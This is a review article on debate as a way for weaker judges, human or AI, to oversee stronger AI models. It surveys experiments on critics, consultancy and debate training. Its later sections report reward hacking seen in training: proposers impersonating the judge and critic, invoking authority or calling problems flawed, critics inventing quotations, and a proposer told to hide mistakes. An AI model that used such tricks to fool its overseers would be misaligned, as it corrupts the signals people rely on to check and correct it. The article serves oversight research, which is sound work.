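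A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective programs than GPT-5.6 Terra when each had four readings, with about the same rate of false alarms. Telling the auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover raised detection even more, by 30.9 points, but also raised false alarms by 20.7 points. Some apparent false alarms may be correct, since in related tests on scientific results and data, Dong found that auditors had flagged real mistakes in material that was supposed to be clean.

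Some errors are hard to find because nobody has said clearly what the right behaviour is. Auditors from three model families all missed 57 of Dong's 110 defective programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written instructions didn't specify what the program should do.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, reviewers struggled more with large changes and with bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where fewer bugs were visible in the change itself. Reviewers usually had more trouble working out what was wrong than knowing where to look. They opened the file containing the bug 95.6% of the time and commented on it 80.2%, but identified the bug only 56.2%.

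Giving AI reviewers more context doesn't always help. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code. But in *SWE-PRBench* (2026), all eight models did worse as researchers gave them more of the surrounding code. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's reviewer could choose what to read.

Critics can also rely too much on the author's own explanation. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do. The code's author had presumably made an honest mistake, but a proposer trained to get past a critic would have an incentive to add such reassurances deliberately.

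But critics sometimes catch errors even when the records agree with each other. Dong tested 25 scientific reports whose incorrect results also appeared in the results file and the log. A program that checked whether the numbers matched flagged none of them. The AI auditor flagged 23 and gave a sound reason for 21 of those.

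## Does debate help people judge correctly?

A rebuttal improves supervision only if the judge can tell when it is right. Researchers test this with human judges by picking questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't, then comparing verdicts reached with and without a debate.

Two early experiments found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer to a question about each. Each argument came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers with the whole story open. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the excerpts as well, but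 adding the arguments did not improve on this (71.7%). In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, at least after a while.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments because the writers in the team's earlier study had argued without seeing each other's work. This time the 16 judges, the better half of a trial group, had five minutes per judgment and could abstain. With only the story and excerpts, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly. With arguments and counter-arguments added, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% wrongly, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

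### Hiding the story from the judge

In both experiments, the judge could search the story instead of relying on the writers. Michael and colleagues showed the judge only the debate and its verified quotations from the story. They also let the judge question the debaters and ask for more rounds. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, where nobody opposed the consultant (p = 0.04). Debates also averaged fewer rounds than consultancies (2.7 against 4.0).

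Much of the advantage measured in these experiments comes from hiding the story from the judge. Before most debates, the judge put the odds close to even, because nobody can guess the plot of an unfamiliar story. The judge then learns something new from any genuine quotation, whether or not an opponent is present. The improvement over guessing therefore reflects both the evidence and the argument. Comparing debate with consultancy comes closer to isolating the opponent's contribution, since a consultant can quote the story too.

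Julian Michael calls the general design "sandwiching" in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The judge starts out knowing less than an expert, and the researchers measure how much closer the protocol brings the judge to the expert's level. Michael and colleagues put the expert's level at about 92.5% for their questions.

In 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But in 11 of the 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 6 the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

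The same study tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those consultancies, compared with 74% when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the right answer.

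Stronger AI debaters changed the result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model acting as a judge picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Letting them question the debaters made no difference. Judges were right more often when they were confident. In debates where they could not question the debaters, they were at least 75% sure of their answers to about two-thirds of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right.

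The researchers also used AI judges to test the effect of varying the debaters' persuasiveness. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Selecting for persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent, but made consultants relatively better at arguing for false answers. If human judges respond the same way, debate would become more useful as models improve.

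The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, so the debaters in these studies are outdated. But the studies' dependence on verified quotations still matters, because without such quotations a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell which version was real.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Unlike the plot of an obscure story, vaccines are a subject on which people already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change. For the COVID-19 claims, they recruited both mainstream and sceptical judges and compared 448 debate sessions with consultancy sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

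The difference between debate and consultancy, in which judges hear only one advocate, was largest among judges with mainstream views. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. A lone advocate could talk well-informed people out of correct beliefs, and an opponent prevented much of that. The 448 debates involved only about 50 judges, who each took part in about nine on average.

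In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments in which 507 people judged less familiar claims about science and technology. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not people have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific ones, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and gave up on it. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioning a single copy, they answered the specific question again. The models had no hidden text to quote from, so participants had no verified evidence to rely on.

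| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

People in the consultancy group gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones, as one would expect if they followed whatever the consultant argued. Even so, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. In the debate group, 35% of those who started with the wrong answer corrected it, while 11% of those who started with the right one abandoned it. Unlike consultancy, debate seems to have helped people tell good arguments from bad ones.

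The evidence that debate helps people judge correctly is modest. The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but it depends on 23 people who changed their minds. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could easily produce with groups of this size.

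Carro and colleagues also balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held the correct general belief. Where one belief was too common, they removed some of its holders at random. This let them observe people changing from wrong to right and from right to wrong, but 41.3% and 57.6% therefore don't show how accurate the public would be. If the same shares of right and wrong answers changed in a better-informed group, debate would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 77% of its members were right at the start. The 77% is a rough estimate because only four people changed from right to wrong.

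Debate also left many misconceptions in place. Participants who began with the wrong general belief were right about the specific claim 20% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did.

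### Panels of judges

A panel can be more accurate than its members if their mistakes differ. Carro and colleagues tested this after their experiment by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, which never met, and counting their votes. The groups' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one person at 90 could outvote two at 40, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. That was the best result of any method they tried with people, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72.

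Voting improves accuracy by about as much as would be expected if judges made mistakes independently. In the experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so under that assumption a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time. When a false argument fools most people, voting lowers accuracy. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of three would be right about 43% of the time under the same assumption.

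Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy in two experiments. In one, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other, each person discussed the question with two AI models assigned to opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which may be due to chance. A developer who wants several opinions on a debate would probably do better to collect them separately.

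### How much does style matter?

In Liu and colleagues' detective experiment, which used only human judges, rewriting one side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The effect isn't purely stylistic, because the padded speeches included an extra supporting reason and another set reordered information to exploit people's tendency to cling to what they hear first.

Adding jargon moved verdicts by 7.2 points, and adding logical fallacies moved them by 7.1. Both kinds of rewriting kept the original plan of evidence and arguments, so they give the best estimates of the effect with content held roughly fixed, although a fallacy changes the reasoning as well as the wording. None of the four kinds of rewriting had a statistically significant effect by itself.

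The experiment also left out the replies that debate is supposed to provide. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. An opponent who could respond might reduce the effect.

When asked after their verdict, only 30% of judges could identify the side that had used the manipulation. Those judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the trick may have kept them from being persuaded by it, but people may also be quicker to call a side biased once they have voted against it. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for such evidence would make them more accurate.

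Overall, these judges identified the culprit only slightly more than half the time. The puzzles were hard because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often thought guilty. The study had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped.

### The conditions that help

Debate has helped most clearly when judges lacked a decisive fact, one debater had reason to reveal it, and the judges could trust the quotation. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, judges could already look up the facts and see the best excerpts, so short arguments could add little. The COVID-19 and technology experiments suggest that debate can also help people who start with mistaken beliefs, though the gains are smaller and less certain.

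Much of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from the harm a dishonest adviser can do without an opponent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that consultancy can itself encourage people to defer too readily to an adviser. Adding an opponent should therefore help a developer less if their model is usually right without one.

Judges also need enough time to hear a reply, and their verdicts are more useful when they can report doubt. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. A developer could use the confident verdicts as training rewards and send the rest to other judges. This would work only while more confident judges are more accurate, which may stop being true if training teaches debaters to make people feel sure.

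## Does debate help a weaker AI model judge a stronger one?

People can't judge as many debates as training would require, so developers would probably have AI models judge most of them. Researchers test such judges by having stronger models debate questions with known answers, then counting how often a weaker model reaches the right verdict. These experiments don't train the models, so no debater learns to exploit the judge.

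AI judges gain most from debate when the debaters have information that the judges lack. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates between persuasive models and 54% of the time without a debate, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Beating the judge's own answer

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

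Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not reliably beat the judge answering alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate, though all of them did better still when they could read the article. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after reading a debate between copies of itself.

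Debate beat consultancy more easily than it beat a judge answering alone, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that always believed the consultant would be right on 50% of questions, however much it knew. A judge answering alone can use its own knowledge, and nobody tries to mislead it. To improve on a judge that already knows 80% of the answers, debate has to correct more mistakes than it causes, even though one debater always argues for the wrong answer.

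Gemma 7B also did worse with debate than alone on the text questions, and Kenton and colleagues thought it was too weak to learn much from the arguments. In the October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate did not significantly help any of three small open models, and Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates, so a judge trained for the job might do better. On the other hand, developers had trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers.

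### Letting the stronger model choose its answer

Outside an experiment, a model normally gives the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge that always accepted it would be 84% accurate without catching any mistakes.

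In these consultancies, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than with consultancy, and for the weaker judges it was lower.

Debate may still give a better training signal, because the opponent widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

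### A critic that can agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer and a critic each gave two speeches, and a judge decided whether the proposer's solution was right. The critic could agree with the proposer, so neither model had to defend an answer it believed was false. Consultancy used the same format without the critic. The researchers also had the judge assess just the solution, which is closest to ordinary AI feedback.

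The problems were 976 programming tasks with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark in which a solver must produce an exact grid.

The researchers measured the judges' performance by macro-F1, because accuracy can reward a judge for accepting everything. Let A be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, B the wrong ones it accepts, C the right ones it rejects and D the wrong ones it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of

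2A / (2A + B + C) and 2D / (2D + B + C),

given here as a percentage. The expression with A measures how well the judge recognises right solutions, and the one with D how well it recognises wrong ones.

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 37.5 because it rejects none of the wrong solutions. A judge that accepts 36 of the right solutions and rejects 24 of the wrong ones is also 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 59.4.

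Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models:

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
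| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed gains of three to five points.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. For the three pairs that benefited, wrongful acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. The critic could point to an input that broke a program, or to a grid that didn't fit the proposer's rule.

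When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solutions, it also had the opposite problem and rejected many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised the model's acceptance rate by 33.3 percentage points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for incorrect ones.

### What makes a critic useful

The researchers concluded that debate helps only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge can alone and the judge checks what the critic says.

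In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two of the pairs gained nothing, so this advantage in the stronger model isn't enough by itself. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. In the other three, judges that saw the critic's opinion ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1.

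To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers counted how often the judge worked through the problem itself in transcripts where it reached the right verdict. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge did so at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. These judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

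Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of the conditions.

Changing the judge gives better evidence that the difference in skill matters. The researchers kept the code debates from the larger Qwen pair but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the 122B model that had written the debates. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 69.2 to 80.5 after consultancy, but only from 83.3 to 83.7 after debate. With debate, the smaller judge did about as well as the larger one. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 14.1 points for the smaller judge and 3.2 points for the larger.

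The result also depended on the judge's prompt, which originally told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to build its own check. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the smaller Qwen judge improved by about eight points in consultancy and one in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7.3, so roughly half of the original advantage came from a prompt that had made consultancy look worse.

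### Do rebuttals help?

Removing the rebuttals changed little. For the three pairs that benefited, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems as a judge that read the full debate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one.

More text didn't cause the improvement either. When the researchers tried two consultants on code, each defending its own solution, the larger Qwen pair's score didn't clearly change and the smaller pair's fell by 5.6 points.

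A developer who wants a verdict on one solution could therefore save money by asking for a single critique. But these critics were free to agree, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object, so there were few false objections to rebut. Rebuttals could matter more against a critic trained to win.

### Adding mathematics

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics for three of the pairs. The judges' macro-F1 scores were:

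| Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

The paper counts the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair as successes, which brings the total to five of eight comparisons. But gpt-oss-20B did just as well when it saw only the solution as it did after a full debate. Reading the proposer's defence had made it accept more wrong solutions, and adding a critic only reversed that effect. Qwen3-4B did five points worse after a full debate than with the solution alone.

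The results for code and puzzles hold up better under this comparison. The three pairs that did better with debate than with consultancy also did 15 to 19 points better with debate than with the solution alone.

The new results also cast doubt on how carefully the judges checked the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain some of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues thought the judges were mostly "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. A judge can also miss the critic's mistake after working through the problem.

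### What counts as a fair comparison?

A reader of the June post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate too. In the earlier example with 60 right solutions out of 100, a judge that tossed a coin would have a macro-F1 of about 49, compared with 37.5 for one that accepted everything, though neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Debate might therefore raise macro-F1 just by making judges accept fewer solutions.

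Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain only about one of the 14 points gained by the larger Qwen pair on code. They also compared the protocols using Youden's J, the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. A judge that accepts right and wrong solutions equally often scores zero. Debate had a higher J than consultancy in all five successful comparisons. For the larger Qwen pair on code, their figures imply that J was about 29 percentage points higher with debate.

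Youden's J is especially relevant to training because it measures how much more often a proposer would win by being right than by being wrong. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue for a similar approach in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Their benchmark compares protocols by how strongly they favour truth-telling over deception. They doubt that earlier debate experiments tell us much about other protocols.

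The same reader complained that a critic free to agree isn't really debating, and that the experiment mainly tested a more elaborate way of grading. This is a serious limitation if the goal is to supervise models that may be dishonest. A judge that copies a helpful critic will do well in this experiment but could do badly when the critic has a reason to mislead it. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format wasn't adversarial and hoped to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial debate.

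The debaters in these experiments also argue in free-form prose, without the step-by-step structure that the theoretical guarantees require. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### A wider gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for playing either side. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

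1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the two debaters defend opposite answers. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. Engels and colleagues had expected the second result because the debaters argue against each other. If the pattern continued, a judge would do about as well with very strong debaters as with moderately strong ones. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, more capable judges did little better either.

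"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 Elo points above the overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for chains of oversight, in which each model, once checked, helps to check a stronger one. They are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden-role game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The chance of success generally fell as the gap grew.

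Debate's lead is misleading because a judge choosing between two answers at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, debate is estimated to do barely better than guessing.

### Tests to run before relying on a debate

A developer can test whether debate is likely to help by taking a sample of problems with known answers and doing the following:

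1. **Check the answer key.** In an earlier experiment on the benchmark BigCodeBench, debate seemed to make judges accept far more wrong programs. The researchers traced this to faults in the benchmark, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of its tasks. One asked for a series covering every day from a start date to an end date, inclusive, but its test expected one day too few.
2. **Have the judge assess the solutions alone.** Record how often it accepts right and wrong solutions separately, since a single accuracy figure can hide a habit of accepting everything.
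3. **Have the critic classify the same solutions.** If it does no better than the judge, a debate will probably add little.
4. **Add the critique and compare the results with the judge's unaided verdicts.** A gain over consultancy may only mean that the proposer's defence was misleading the judge. Adding rebuttals then shows whether they are worth their cost.
5. **Include some critiques that are deliberately wrong.** A judge that follows them is trusting the critic instead of checking its claims.

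The sample needs to be fairly large. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 6.1 to 22.7 points for the Gemini pair on 120 puzzles, and 10.5 to 17.8 points for the larger Qwen pair on 976 programming tasks. The developer should also repeat the tests after changing the models or their prompts, since either change can shrink the gain considerably.

Work that is too hard for anyone to check has no answer key, so a developer would have to run these tests on easier problems. A critic that beats the judge on those problems may lose its advantage on the harder work, and the tests wouldn't reveal the loss.

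## What do models learn when they are trained to win debates?

In debate training, every verdict changes the debaters. They gradually learn whatever moves the judge, whether that is a sound argument or a trick.

In one training step, the same model writes a solution and, under different instructions, a critique of it. A judge with frozen weights votes, and the training algorithm updates the model using the rewards described earlier, r for the proposer and 1 − r for the critic.

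The algorithm has to compare several responses to the same prompt, so Kenton and colleagues pick one turn at random for each problem. If they pick the critic's turn, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. If three critiques score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the update favours the third over the first. If they pick the proposer's turn, the model writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique and verdict.

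*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early experiment, trained small Llama models to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge couldn't see. After training, the judge was right about 4 percentage points more often, while training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, brought no clear gain. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Their rebuttals seemed to matter little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% when neither side saw the other's case.

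### DeepMind's experiment

Those debaters could not choose their answers, so that experiment couldn't show whether debate training improves answers. Kenton, Janzer and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They used half of the problems for training and half for testing.

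The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker of the two for most of the training.

The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, the model was rewarded for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

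| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate closed this share of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

That figure is rough because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were about 75.9%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the same gain would close roughly two-thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

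After the peak, the baseline's accuracy declined as training went on, while accuracy under debate levelled off. This difference matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer would need an answer key to know when to stop training the baseline. Otherwise the developer would see only the reward, which kept rising.

Slower learning may explain part of this stability. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only about half of each batch to train the proposer. A baseline slowed in the same way would presumably also take longer to go wrong. Slower learning alone is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

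### How the proposer hacked the judge

Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. After more training, 75 are still right, but the judge now accepts 74 of them and 20 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94 although the solutions are no better.

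Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. If the judge accepts A right and B wrong solutions, and rejects C right and D wrong ones, the coefficient is

(AD − BC) / √((A + B)(A + C)(B + D)(C + D)).

In the example it falls from 0.73 to 0.34. In the baseline runs it fell steadily, while under debate it stayed stable for much longer.

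The solution to the letter-typing problem, which included approving remarks written in the voices of the judge and a critic, was typical of the baseline. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonations, and by 60% nearly all did. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

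Tricks like these spread easily from one problem to another. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the baseline earned high rewards on those problems sooner, and its reward on unseen problems fell less than that of a model trained on correct answers. The researchers suggest that a phrase that fools the judge on one problem may work on any other, while mathematical skill depends more on the problem. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour much more widely.

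In their post on the study, the DeepMind researchers worry that a coding model that earns rewards by altering its tests might learn a general habit of ignoring what its users want. They did not test whether debate prevents that.

Two attempted fixes that did not use a critic failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Requiring solutions to be written in short numbered steps lowered peak performance and made the later decline worse.

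With a critic, the impersonations did not develop. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The researchers don't know exactly which kinds of hacking the critic prevented.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long responses. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer. It soon won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

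A critic that nearly always wins leaves the proposer with almost nothing to learn from. If its attacks lower the average reward to 0.03 for right solutions and 0.01 for wrong ones, the difference is only 0.02, which random variation in the votes can easily hide.

The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before it writes, so it can tailor its attack to that solution and that judge. The proposer has to write a solution that will withstand an attack it hasn't seen.

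Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further a critique went over the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game.

A 150-word limit suppresses long-winded attacks, but it also prevents the critic from explaining an error that takes longer to set out. The researchers think debate training leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A developer would therefore have to tune the restraint, and would find it hard to tell whether the setting was right on work without an answer key.

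The researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training to see whether the two sides were still learning. Later proposers beat the same critics more often until about 40% of the way through training, when accuracy also levelled off. Later critics did better against the same proposers until about 25%. The researchers saw no clear cycles in which each side kept countering the other's latest strategy without overall progress.

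Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Some of their later objections exposed steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. Others exploited the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won the critic a vote or two but rarely a majority.

### A weaker judge and an order to deceive

Kenton and colleagues tested how much a judge can rely on the debaters by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could hardly solve the problems itself, and training without a critic then led to faster hacking. Adding a critique made the verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate, and adding the proposer's rebuttal improved both further.

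With the rebuttal, the proposer was almost as accurate as it had been under the ordinary judge with only a critique. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the ordinary judge. A rebuttal may therefore be worth adding only when the judge can't check a critique on its own.

The arguments were poor. Facing the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations, but its rebuttal still seemed to turn the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

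In another test, the researchers told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its work and give a wrong final answer. It complied at first, sometimes so clumsily that the visible solution mentioned the instruction. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy recovered to about the same peak as with normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic, but accuracy peaked higher with debate, which also kept the judge more reliable.

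The likely reason is that models could win more easily by giving a right answer than by defending a wrong one. This is encouraging but modest evidence, as Kenton and colleagues accept. An instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn. A tendency to deceive acquired in earlier training would be harder to unlearn, and they left that case for later work.

### Critics that attack everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their study with a smaller experiment from July 2026, in which judge hacking got worse during debate training. Copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, debated the harder problems from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers capped the length of its responses, including its private reasoning, to leave room for improvement.

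In the longer version of the game, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied and the critic spoke last. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between those of a model trained without a critic and a model trained on correct answers.

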